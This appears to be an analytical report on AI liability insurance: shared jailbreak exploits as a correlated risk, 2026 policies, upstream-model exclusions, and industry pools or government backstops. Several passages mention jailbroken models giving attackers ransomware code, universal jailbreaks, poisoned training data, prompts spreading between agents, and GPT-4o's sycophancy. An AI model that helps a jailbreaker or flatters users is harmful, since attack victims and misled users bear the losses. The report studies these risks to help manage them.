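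Supporters of low limits that rise accept exclusions as a way to remove cover that nobody priced, but object that an insurer that only excludes AI learns nothing about AI claims and has no obvious way to return to the market. They also fear a repeat of what followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, and construction projects and airlines that needed it stopped until governments stepped in.

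AIUC, the lead author's employer, sells AI insurance and maintains AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents that the report compares with three others. The report discloses that three of its authors work at AIUC. Four more work for QBE, an insurer that backs one of the policies described below. The other authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Only the lead author necessarily endorses every claim. The 2030 goal is an interested party's statement of belief.

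Insurers usually enter a new market by offering small limits and raising them as claims data accumulates. Trout and colleagues think this simple approach will not work for AI. They use an estimate that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents would handle tasks 64 times as long after two years, and claims from earlier systems would be of little use for predicting losses from later ones.

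Insurers would use tests to make up for much of the missing claims history. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails in normal use. In red teaming, testers attack the system to find out how badly it can fail. Insurers would repeat both regularly, perhaps every quarter, and offer better terms to customers with good results.

Insurers have covered a dangerous technology before when they had little loss data. In the 1970s, insurers of US nuclear plants estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found the estimate to be of the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout and colleagues credit some of the insurers' accuracy to the engineers they employed to inspect the plants.

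The precedent is encouraging for ordinary AI failures but less so for jailbreaks. People constantly invent new jailbreaks, which was not true of reactor failures, and a red team can only try the attacks it thinks of. A shared exploit could also appear and disappear between two quarterly tests. Even a perfect test of each provider separately would not show how much their weaknesses overlap, which is what an insurer most needs to know before raising limits. Two providers might each withstand 99 percent of attacks, but the insurer's worst year depends on whether the remaining 1 percent is the same for both.

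### Six ways for AI losses to accumulate

Trout and colleagues list six sources of accumulation risk.

| Source | How it could affect many policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal change | A ruling or new law expands liability for many policyholders | Unforeseen changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s |
| Cloud dependence | Three companies supply about 60 percent of the cloud services that AI agents run on | An outage or attack disables a whole region |
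| Application developers | A flaw in a popular product affects all its customers | Researchers found a weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce that could expose customer records |
| Model providers | A flaw in a model spreads to the products built on it | In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change when users found it sycophantic |
| Universal vulnerabilities | A weakness common to the technology affects all agents within a short time | Universal jailbreaks, poisoned training data, and malicious prompts that spread from agent to agent |
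| Interacting agents | Agents react to each other and amplify an error | Microsoft's Bing chatbot picked up posts about its own "evil" persona, which then became easier to trigger |

Shared exploits count as universal vulnerabilities, but legal change could make the same event costlier. If one exploit led to hundreds of lawsuits, the first appeals court ruling that held a provider liable for a stranger's misuse would raise the value of every other claim.

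Trout and colleagues are fairly optimistic about universal vulnerabilities because no attack exploiting one has yet caused a major loss, and because developers fix AI systems quickly, often replacing large parts of the technology within months.

Fast patching gives insurers an advantage they lacked in older liability disasters. Asbestos harmed people for decades before the lawsuits arrived, so a single cause led to claims on decades of policies. If providers block a jailbreak within a week, nearly all the misuse falls in one policy year, and the damages an insurer owes cannot exceed the limits it sold for that year.

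But blocking a jailbreak doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Ransomware written before the provider's fix still works afterward. A fix also requires a provider that responds, and Moonshot didn't respond for six weeks after it was warned about a jailbreak. If anyone can download the model, the provider cannot fix the copies people already have.

The lack of a major loss so far is weaker evidence. The fully shared risk in the earlier example would usually go ten years without a claim, and capable AI agents have been on sale for far less time.

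A third piece of evidence is AIUC's own analysis, which Trout and colleagues include. In it, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy for strong conclusions and think the cost of the worst incidents is rising. The falling rate offers little reassurance to an insurer worried about accumulation, because it averages over millions of separate uses and a shared exploit would be one event.

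### What the eight-part plan does about correlated losses

The plan covers incident data, catastrophe modelling, standards, contract wording, customer selection, pricing, monitoring, and claims handling. Most of it would help insurers deal with one policyholder at a time, but a few parts apply directly to shared exploits.

By pooling incident data, insurers could discover that claims at several of them came from one jailbreak, a link that each might miss alone. Trout and colleagues doubt that AI companies will voluntarily report embarrassing near misses, and want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

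They also want insurers to map what their policyholders have in common, such as model providers, cloud companies and software tools. They say nobody tracks this systematically. The map would help more with outages than with shared exploits, unless it also recorded how similar the providers' safeguards are.

They propose "circuit-breakers" that slow or isolate groups of agents when something abnormal happens, much as stock exchanges halt trading, and firewalls to stop malicious prompts spreading between organisations. These measures would do more against a self-spreading attack than against a jailbreak that people copy from a forum and type in themselves.

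A widely accepted standard would give courts a reference point for reasonable care, so a single ruling would be less likely to change every policyholder's liability at once. But if insurers reward all their customers for installing the same safeguards, a jailbreak that defeats them may work nearly everywhere. Insurers could reduce that danger by rewarding test results instead of particular products.

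### Policies on sale in 2026

Small specialist firms write most of the new AI policies on behalf of larger insurers. Armilla, for example, is a Lloyd's coverholder, meaning that insurers at Lloyd's have authorised it to issue policies in their name. Its backers include Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex, according to Armilla AI. It launched its liability policy in April 2025. Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* describes the firm as protecting both businesses that use AI and companies that sell it.

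Armilla AI (2026) announced in January that it had raised its coverage limit to $25 million per organisation. The policy covers claims over model errors, harmful or misleading outputs, and wrong decisions by agents. It also covers leaked data, damage to other people's property and some regulatory costs, and now includes traditional general liability. Each policy comes with an independent certification of the customer's AI system.

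This is much broader than an earlier version. Armilla AI's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* explains that a single mistake was not enough to trigger the earlier policy. It paid if a model's performance declined, for example if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. A jailbreak would probably not have met that test, because a chatbot can help one attacker write ransomware and still answer everyone else as accurately as before.

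The newer policy could plausibly cover a jailbreak as a harmful output. But Armilla did not mention jailbreaks or crimes by users in its announcement, so its affirmative coverage is nearly as unclear on this point as the older policies it supplements. The policy wording may be clearer.

Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) describes a joint package in which Chaucer provides $10 million of cyber cover and Armilla at least $25 million of AI liability cover. Chaucer's part pays for breaches, ransomware and failures of technology services. Armilla's part pays for losses caused by a model's behaviour "where no cyber event has occurred". Agreed rules divide mixed claims by type of harm.

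Suppose the software firm from the hospital example has bought this package. Its chatbot gave an attacker ransomware code, but nobody broke into the firm's own systems. If "cyber event" means an attack on the policyholder, none has occurred and Armilla's part should cover the claim. If the term includes the attack on the hospital, the claim may fall under Chaucer's smaller limit. If a jailbreak led to a poisoning instead, the claim would clearly fall under Armilla's part. Chaucer also backs Armilla's policy, so dividing the claim determines which limit applies but doesn't remove Chaucer's accumulation risk.

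Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, sells a smaller policy. Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's* reported limits of up to $8.5 million for US companies at launch. When Atrium and QBE later joined Apollo in sharing the risk, the limit rose 9 percent, to $9.25 million per policyholder, according to Atrium.

The policy covers other people's claims over AI-generated outputs, including legal costs and damages, according to Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium and QBE*. Ransomware code from a chatbot is such an output, so the policy would seem to cover a jailbreak claim unless it excludes criminal misuse.

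Even then, a deployer could lose its cover before it is sued. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes Testudo's policy as claims-made, meaning that it covers claims made during the policy period, whenever the harm happened. Lawsuits over one shared exploit might arrive over two years, and at the first renewal the insurer could exclude that jailbreak by name. A deployer sued afterwards might have no cover unless it had already reported the incident. The exclusion would pass part of the accumulated loss from the insurer back to its customers.

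Newer firms are trying other designs. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. That is less than half of one Armilla policy limit. Testudo's chief executive told S&P Global that the start-ups entering the market "all have a different approach". This variety is good for experimentation but makes their policies hard to compare or stack in a tower.

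### Excluding failures of the upstream model

For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the upstream model, the provider's model on which a deployer builds its product. Their examples are outages, systemic defects and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). A deployer can do little about such failures, and a single failure could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

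The mathematics supports some restriction of this kind. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, model a portfolio in which a common failure happens with probability q each year. Let S be the average loss per policy in a year with the common failure, and I the average loss in an ordinary year. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy does not fall to zero but approaches:

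q × (1 − q) × (S − I)²

In an example with invented figures, q is 1 percent and ordinary claims average $20,000 per policy. In a year with a common failure, one policyholder in ten claims the full limit of $20 million, so claims average $2 million per policy. The expected loss is then about $40,000 per policy. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical scatter around that figure and is about $197,000 however many policies the insurer sells. Cutting the limit to $10 million roughly halves the standard deviation, and excluding the common failure removes it. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop for such losses.

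Armilla's policy seems to cover more than this advice recommends. It lists hallucinations among the covered errors, and its announcement makes no exception for those that originate in a provider's model. Insurers that follow the advice would offer less cover than some customers can already buy.

The exclusion would remove cover for a shared exploit only if a jailbreak counts as a failure of the upstream model. Trout and colleagues list universal vulnerabilities separately from the failures of model providers, so a narrow exclusion might leave shared exploits covered, and the insurer would keep the accumulation risk that the exclusion was supposed to control. But a jailbreak that many users can repeat looks much like a systemic defect, and an insurer facing hundreds of claims would surely argue that it was one.

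To settle a claim, an adjuster has to find out whether the loss came from the model or from the deployer's product. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the model without the deployer's software. If the bare model also gives the forbidden help, the loss is attributed to the model and the policy does not pay. If it refuses, the deployer probably weakened the safeguards and is covered. Most shared exploits would work on the bare model, so most deployers' claims for them would be denied.

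Fast patching makes jailbreaks less dangerous, but it also makes this test less reliable. If the provider blocks the jailbreak within days and the claim arrives a year later, the adjuster will run the prompt, the current model will refuse, and the deployer will wrongly appear to be at fault. A fair test needs the model version that was running at the time of the attack and a record of what the attacker typed. Trout and colleagues say the exclusion is effectively unenforceable without good logs, which is one reason they want safety standards to require them.

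Even a broad exclusion would leave deployers some useful cover. The policy could still pay if a jailbreak succeeded because a software firm had switched off the provider's content filter or given its chatbot access to tools it did not need, since that would be the deployer's own failure. If many firms had made the same mistake, a shared exploit could still lead to many valid claims at once, though presumably fewer than without the exclusion.

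The other weak point is crime. Trout and colleagues write that insurers will always struggle to control or price the criminal misuse of AI. One reason they give is that insurance can encourage criminals, as when a ransomware gang earns more because its victims have cover. That reason applies poorly to a jailbreak lawsuit, where the insurer pays the victims and the attacker gets nothing. Pricing is still hard, though, because testers can measure how much effort a jailbreak takes but not how many people will use it to hurt someone.

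Insurers may therefore sell billions of dollars of cover by 2030 but very little for shared exploits. An insurer that excludes upstream failures can raise its limits without owing more after a shared exploit. A deployer with a $1 billion tower of policies would be well protected against its own agents' mistakes but might have no cover for a jailbreak of the underlying model.

A policy that excluded failures of the upstream model would be nearly worthless to providers, because that model is their own. Most of the plan concerns the developers and deployers who build on providers' models, since there are enough of them for pooling to work. Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering pricing. They find that an insurer can price cover for an agent in a defined and monitored role, but not for an unrestricted general-purpose agent, because its past behaviour is too varied to compare.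 For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues would rely on an industry mutual and the government.

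## The case for an industry pool and a government backstop

Some people think private insurers can pay only the first part of the losses a shared exploit might cause. They propose that providers jointly pay the next part and that the government cover anything larger. The United States has organised liability for nuclear accidents in a similar way for decades, and most of the AI proposals start from that system.

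### How much private insurers could pay

Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurance markets but not exceed their capacity. As a rule of thumb, they call losses above about $50 billion "societal-scale" and think private markets could not cover most of them. For comparison, they value the property destroyed on 11 September 2001 at $42 billion in 2026 dollars, a loss that led insurers to withdraw terrorism cover.

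By this measure, insurers could afford the $5 billion shared exploit in the earlier example of ten providers, but they have not offered to cover anything like it. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, according to CSIS. Even if all ten providers could buy that much, their insurers would pay at most $3 billion. Better information or higher premiums could make insurers willing to cover a $5 billion loss, but they would not have enough money to cover a $100 billion loss.

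Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before a planned stock market listing. In it, the company warned investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also said that people might get around its safeguards. Its current insurance policies, it said, "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

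Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this one is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a loss unrelated to any catastrophe, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

### How the nuclear system works

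In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own. Congress therefore passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, in which the government promised up to $500 million per accident on top of $60 million of private insurance. Starting in 1975, Congress replaced most of the government's promise with money from the nuclear industry. Today's system has two layers of funding and a political commitment beyond them.

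The operator of each large nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for the site. It buys this from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of many insurers.

The **industry layer** applies when an accident costs more than $500 million. Every operator in the country then owes a retrospective charge, a bill that arrives only after the loss. Since an inflation adjustment in October 2023, the maximum charge has been about $158 million per reactor for each accident, with no more than about $24.7 million due in any one year. With about 95 reactors, the charges add up to roughly $15 billion. Trout and colleagues use an older figure of about $13 billion. Nobody holds this money in advance, and collecting all of it would take more than six years.

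The Act caps the operators' total liability at the sum of the two layers. For damage above that cap, Congress committed itself to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public fully and promptly. It would have to pass a new law to spend any money. This commitment is weaker than the one Trout and colleagues describe, in which the government covers everything above the cap.

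No accident has drawn on the layers above private insurance. The largest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which private insurance paid. Trout and colleagues note that the government has so far made a modest profit from the arrangement.

The table shows how layers of the same size for AI would apply to losses of $5 billion and $100 billion. In two rows, one provider bears all the liability, much as a nuclear accident happens at one site. In the other two, ten providers share it equally, each with its own $500 million policy, and the industry layer treats the whole loss as one event.

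| Loss | Private insurers pay | Industry layer pays | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion, one provider | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion, ten providers | $5 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $100 billion, one provider | $0.5 billion | $15 billion | $84.5 billion |
| $100 billion, ten providers | $5 billion | $15 billion | $80 billion |

When a shared exploit costs ten providers $500 million each, private insurers pay the whole $5 billion and the industry layer pays nothing. The layers are meant to keep private insurers from bearing a loss that large, and they do this for nuclear insurers because accidents happen at one site at a time. An AI version would need a limit on the total private insurers pay for one event across all providers. If that limit were $500 million, the industry layer would pay the other $4.5 billion, as it does when one provider is responsible for the whole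 loss.

After a $100 billion loss, at least $80 billion of the victims' compensation would depend on a vote in Congress. Some jailbreak scenarios involve much larger losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct, health-related losses in the United States alone. If someone used a jailbroken model to start a comparable pandemic, layers totaling $15.5 billion would cover about $1 of every $650 in losses.

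### What the AI proposals would change

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) contains the most complete adaptation of the nuclear system. The proposal would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Lawmakers might define such events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the weapons involved, or harm to critical infrastructure. Providers would have to carry insurance for these events, and their liability would be strict, exclusive and limited.

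Strict liability means victims would not have to show that the provider was careless, and exclusive liability means they could sue only the provider. Exclusive liability would help with accumulation, because victims of a shared exploit could no longer sue hundreds of deployers, each with an insurer that has to pay for a defence. But Trout and colleagues point out that such rules usually govern only whom the victims can sue. A provider could still use its contracts to recover the money from deployers, whose insurers would then bear the loss.

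Exclusive liability might also make deployers less careful. A software firm has less reason to keep a content filter on if nobody can sue it. Trout accepts that deployers can help prevent harm, but thinks their influence shrinks as models become more autonomous. That argument is more convincing for an accident caused by an autonomous agent than for a jailbreak, where a deployer's filter may help stop the attacker.

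The limit on liability is meant to keep premiums affordable. It favors providers less than it may seem to, because bankruptcy already limits what victims can recover. Trout proposes setting the cap well above what a provider could pay and requiring the provider to buy insurance for the difference. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make providers more careful. Private insurers could cover only a fraction of $200 billion, and he expects governments to reinsure or indemnify the risks that private insurers cannot take.

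Scholars disagree about whether to make liability easier to insure. Trout and colleagues report that their co-author Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would expand punitive damages so that a provider responsible for a near miss pays for the catastrophe it risked. Other scholars would limit or bar punitive damages to keep the risk insurable. Weil's approach would give providers a stronger reason to be careful before a catastrophe, but it would make claims much harder for insurers to predict.

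Trout gives several reasons for making insurance compulsory. The most successful providers may be the ones that most underestimate the risk, because doing so lets them spend less on safety and move faster. A premium turns an uncertain future loss into a bill due now. Compulsory cover also stops the safest providers from opting out and leaving the insurer with the most dangerous ones.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for a narrower insurance mandate, covering only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude and applying only to a few major developers. By then he worked for AIUC, which did not fund the paper. A single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, would provide the cover. He considers a broader mandate that includes routine risks worse, for reasons that depend on when insurers reduce harm.

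He would also bar pure captives. A captive is an insurer owned by its customers, and a pure captive has one owner and insures only that owner. A provider could use one to satisfy the law without transferring any risk.

Another approach is shared residual liability, the subject of Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). In the version Trout and colleagues describe, the provider responsible for a catastrophe pays first, and if the damages would bankrupt it, the rest of the industry pays what remains. This scheme needs no fund or premium, and it gives every provider a reason to care about its competitors' safeguards.

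Residual liability would be unusually hard to sustain after a shared exploit, because the companies that have to pay for a bankrupt competitor would face lawsuits of their own. Suppose ten providers owe $10 billion each and two of them cannot pay anything. The other eight then owe $12.5 billion each. If that bankrupts another two, the remaining six owe about $16.7 billion each. Without a cap on what each survivor owes, one bankruptcy could lead to the next. Insurers would also dislike residual liability, since a policy for a careful provider would expose them to the failures of careless ones.

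CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, which is needed to decide sensibly how large each layer of coverage should be. Federal money would come only after money from insurers and the industry. CSIS gives the example of about $500 million of private money and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. It attributes these sizes to Trout and colleagues, who call the proportions in their diagram of an AI coverage tower illustrative.

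CSIS also wants the law to specify in advance what counts as a catastrophic AI event. It suggests that the law define a category of model failure, set a threshold for the total loss, and designate an official to certify that an event qualifies. A definition based on the failure of one model could miss a shared exploit. If the threshold were $20 billion per model, ten providers with losses of $5 billion each would all fall below it, even though their losses would total $50 billion.

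The official would have to decide that those losses came from the same jailbreak before adding them together. An exclusion for shared exploits has the same difficulty, but a backstop would reverse the provider's incentive, because the provider would get federal money by showing that the jailbreak was shared. If the exclusion and the backstop defined a shared jailbreak differently, a provider could lose its private cover and still not qualify for federal help.

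The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", as CSIS reports. They note that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. Abraham and Sharkey's argument works for ordinary AI claims, but a backstop is not meant to cover those. CSIS, for its part, overlooks that providers and insurers might take more risk because they knew the backstop was there.

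### When every member is hit at once

A mutual is poorly suited to covering a shared exploit. Suppose the ten providers in the earlier example form a mutual that divides all losses equally. If only one provider faces a $500 million claim, each member pays $50 million, which saves that provider $450 million. If a shared exploit hits all ten with claims of that size, each member's share of the total is $500 million, so the mutual saves them nothing.

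Nuclear operators are in a better position than AI providers because an accident at one reactor leaves more than ninety others undamaged, and their owners can help to pay. Regulators might shut down similar reactors afterwards, but the owners would not all face claims from victims.

The objection applies only if a shared jailbreak also causes similar losses at each provider. A jailbreak could work on ten providers' models while most of the damage came from one attacker using one of them. Suppose that attack costs $4 billion and the other attacks cost each provider $100 million, for the same total of $5 billion. A mutual would cut the worst-hit provider's bill from $4.1 billion to $500 million, with each of the other nine members also paying $500 million. A mutual would therefore be useful after some shared exploits, but not when hundreds of similar attacks are spread evenly across its members.

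Supporters have three replies for the evenly spread case.

*Members can build a fund before anything happens.* A mutual cannot spread the loss across members in the year of a shared exploit, but it can spread it across years. This takes a long time. If the risk is fully shared, expected claims are $100 million a year. A mutual that charged exactly that would need fifty years to save $5 billion, ignoring investment returns, and there is a 64 percent chance that a shared exploit would happen first. If it charged five times as much, or $50 million a year per provider, it would need ten years and the chance would fall to 18 percent, but it would still need outside money to cover a loss in the early years.

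*Members can pay afterwards.* If the pool charges members only after a loss, it doesn't need to build up a fund beforehand. If ten providers shared a $15 billion layer equally and paid at the pace of the nuclear scheme, each would owe about $235 million a year for more than six years. A large provider could manage that, but a small one might not survive it. Among large providers, EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, although it also had a net loss of $80.7 billion.

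The charges would also come at a bad time, when every member was defending its own lawsuits and the government might have ordered some models offline, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. The victims would need money before the members had it. A government could pay the victims immediately and collect from the providers over several years. That would be a loan to the industry, a much smaller commitment than paying for the loss.

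*Members can inspect one another.* The mutual is meant to prevent shared exploits as well as pay for them. Trout's example is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by nuclear utilities. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility did not heed the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer both lost their jobs.

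Unlike any single insurer, a similar body for AI could test the same jailbreaks on every member's models to find out how much their weaknesses overlap. It could warn the other members as soon as one of them discovered a new technique. It could also use several companies' logs to help decide whether two incidents came from the same jailbreak. But its owners would receive federal money if it found a common cause, so somebody independent would have to check its findings.

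In some respects, the nuclear comparison makes AI companies look better suited to an industry pool than they are. NEIL mainly insures the utilities' own plants against damage and outages, not the claims of people harmed by an accident. Utilities also tend to serve separate regions, so they lose little by helping each other. Trout himself says AI companies are in a race for market share that may decide which of them survive. He hopes they would cooperate anyway, because a disaster at one company would damage public trust in all of them.

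Some providers would remain outside the pool. The Chinese provider Moonshot, for example, would not have to join an American mutual unless Congress made membership a condition of doing business in the United States. A jailbreak that started on an outside provider's model could still spread to members' models.

### Borrowing from investors

If members cannot pay for each other, the money has to come from outside the industry. Catastrophe bonds are one way to get it. An insurer sells bonds that pay a high rate of interest and keeps the investors' money in a trust. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, and the insurer uses it to pay claims. Since the money is already in the trust, the insurer doesn't have to worry that the investors will fail to pay.

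Financial markets are far larger than the insurance industry, so they could supply far more capital than insurers can, but so far they have supplied very little. Trout and colleagues put catastrophe bonds at about 0.5 percent of the cyber insurance market. At the same share, the bonds would provide $75 million of a $15 billion layer for AI.

Bonds are expensive because the full amount has to sit in the trust. Lawsuits would make this worse, because it might take years to learn how much a shared exploit had cost, and the investors' money would have to stay in the trust until then. A bond that paid on early signs of a shared exploit would avoid the wait, but the payment might be much larger or smaller than the eventual loss.

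Some supporters hope the price of the bonds would show what investors think about the danger. Trout and colleagues doubt it, because providers know much more about their models than investors do, and someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk.

Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market, but an AI catastrophe might be closely tied to it. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index of large US companies since ChatGPT's release. A severe shared exploit could cost investors their bonds and cut the value of their shares in the same week, so they would probably demand even more interest.

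### What terrorism insurance suggests about moral hazard

Governments can borrow more than any insurer and do not have to withdraw from the market after a bad year. But AI providers may take less care if the government pays for the worst outcomes.

Opponents can point to the federal terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created in 2002. Under rules from 2015, each insurer pays its losses from a certified attack up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the programme. The government pays 80 percent of losses above that, until total losses in the year reach $100 billion. Insurers pay nothing in advance, but the Treasury can later recover some of the money through surcharges on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. CSIS accepts that criticism and prefers the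 Price-Anderson model.

The two designs would divide the losses from a $5 billion shared exploit differently. Suppose insurers cover the first $500 million under both. Under the terrorism formula, they would also pay a fifth of the remaining $4.5 billion, for a total of $1.4 billion, and the government would pay $3.6 billion. Fully insured providers would pay only their premiums and any later surcharge. Under the nuclear formula, the providers would pay $4.5 billion and the government would pay nothing.

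This changes what the providers gain from preventing the loss. If joint research costing $10 million a year cut the annual chance of this event from 2 percent to 1 percent, it would save an average of $50 million a year. Under the terrorism formula, $36 million of that would go to the government and $14 million to the insurers, so the providers would benefit only if their premiums or surcharges fell. Under the nuclear formula, the providers would save $45 million, or $4.5 million each, and each would pay $1 million for the research.

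The nuclear formula does not fully remove moral hazard. If one provider paid for all the research, it would spend $10 million to save itself $4.5 million. Each provider would prefer to let the others pay, so supporters want a mutual that can compel its members to contribute.

The evidence from terrorism insurance is also an imperfect guide to AI. Providers design the safeguards that a jailbreak defeats, so they have more control over their risk than building owners, who can hire guards but cannot do much about the terrorists. A subsidy that makes providers careless could therefore do more damage than one that makes building owners careless.

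Trout and colleagues answer the moral hazard objection by arguing that a government will help after a large enough disaster whether or not it promised to, and that companies know this. Refusing to create a backstop leaves that expectation in place and gets the government nothing in return. If the government promises help openly, it can set conditions such as premiums, better security or more disclosure. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private tester could produce.

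This is a good argument for charging for a backstop, but a weaker one for protecting the providers. A government could compensate the victims of a shared exploit and still let a careless provider go bankrupt. The Price-Anderson design doesn't do that, because it caps the operators' liability at the top of the industry layer. In the $100 billion example, the providers would not be legally required to pay any of the last $80 billion or more.

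Trout defends a cap by arguing that companies could not pay the excess anyway, but that depends on the company. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and could pay far more than its share of a $15 billion layer. A single cap set by Congress for the whole industry might be too low to worry Google yet high enough to bankrupt a smaller provider.

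## The case that insurance will not make models safer

A policy, an industry pool or a backstop could pay the victims of a shared exploit without doing anything to prevent one. Many people who want providers insured hope that insurance will also help prevent exploits. Sceptics expect that it won't, and point to cyber insurance, which US officials once thought would make companies more secure.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the optimistic case in a 2012 article, which they condensed in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. They think insurers can regulate some conduct better than governments, partly because an insurer that demands wasteful precautions loses customers. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money whenever the customer avoids a loss. It also sees many customers' claims, so it can work out which precautions are worth their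 cost and offer discounts for them. Car insurers, for example, often take 20 percent off the premium for owners who install Lojack, a transmitter that makes a stolen car much easier to recover.

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz call this the "regulation thesis" and are among its critics. According to Trout, nobody disputes that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but people disagree about how often they reduce it below what it would have been without insurance.

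Suppose an uninsured provider takes enough care to hold the expected harm from jailbreaks to $10 million a year. Once insured, it takes less care, and the expected harm rises to $14 million. Its insurer then demands better monitoring, which brings the figure down to $11 million. The insurer has reduced expected harm by $3 million a year, but it is still $1 million higher than if the provider had never bought a policy. Trout uses the term "net regulatory effect" only when insurance leaves harm lower than it was without insurance, which here means below $10 million.

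Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competing insurers have much reason to make customers safer. If one insurer pays engineers to do this for a customer, a competitor that didn't pay for the work can offer that customer a lower premium the following year.

### Why cyber insurers seldom rewarded good security

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to grow the cyber insurance market. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which defences worked, offer discounts for them, and update their security requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. The market did grow, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little to strengthen companies' security. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, published a month later, they explain why they expect the same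 with AI.

Cyber insurers started with very little data. State laws made companies report thefts of personal information, but most victims of ransomware or espionage did not have to report and kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods, so old records did not predict new losses well. In 2019 and 2020 ransomware claims rose so sharply that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Data on jailbreaks may be even harder to collect. A hospital knows when ransomware has locked its files, but it may never learn that the attacker wrote the ransomware with a chatbot.

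Insurers also had trouble judging how secure a customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. A technical inspection might have caught the mistake, but brokers and customers wanted an easy application process, and insurers that insisted on inspections could lose business to competitors that didn't.

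Most insurers couldn't measure security well, so they based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that such crude measures may keep insurers solvent. But a company that spends heavily on security pays about the same premium as a careless competitor of the same size, so the premium gives it no reason to spend the money.

A liability insurer can also cut its losses by making its customers harder to sue. After a cyberattack, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards failed, because that information might help the victims in court. As a result, even insurers' own claims files may not show which safeguards were in place, and the insurers cannot learn what to demand from the next customer.

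The same conflict would arise after a shared exploit. Other providers could fix their models faster if they had a frank account of how the jailbreak got past the first provider's filters. But that account would also be strong evidence against the first provider, so a lawyer hired to limit the claim would want as little of it in writing as possible.

### Did insured companies become more secure?

Insurers did demand some stronger controls, and multi-factor login is their best-known success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making it standard. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, also think insurers have improved their customers' basic security through the conditions they set. They wrote for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance chief executives, but they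 still call the hope of a more powerful role for insurers "yet to be fully realised" and find that most insurers struggle to assess cyber risk.

Some of the figures in their report concern compensation, which the sceptics don't dispute. In data from the United States, Canada and Britain, insurance covered close to 70 percent of the cost of incidents at small and medium-sized policyholders. According to brokers' data, 92 percent of the potential losses that policyholders reported fell within the terms of their cover.

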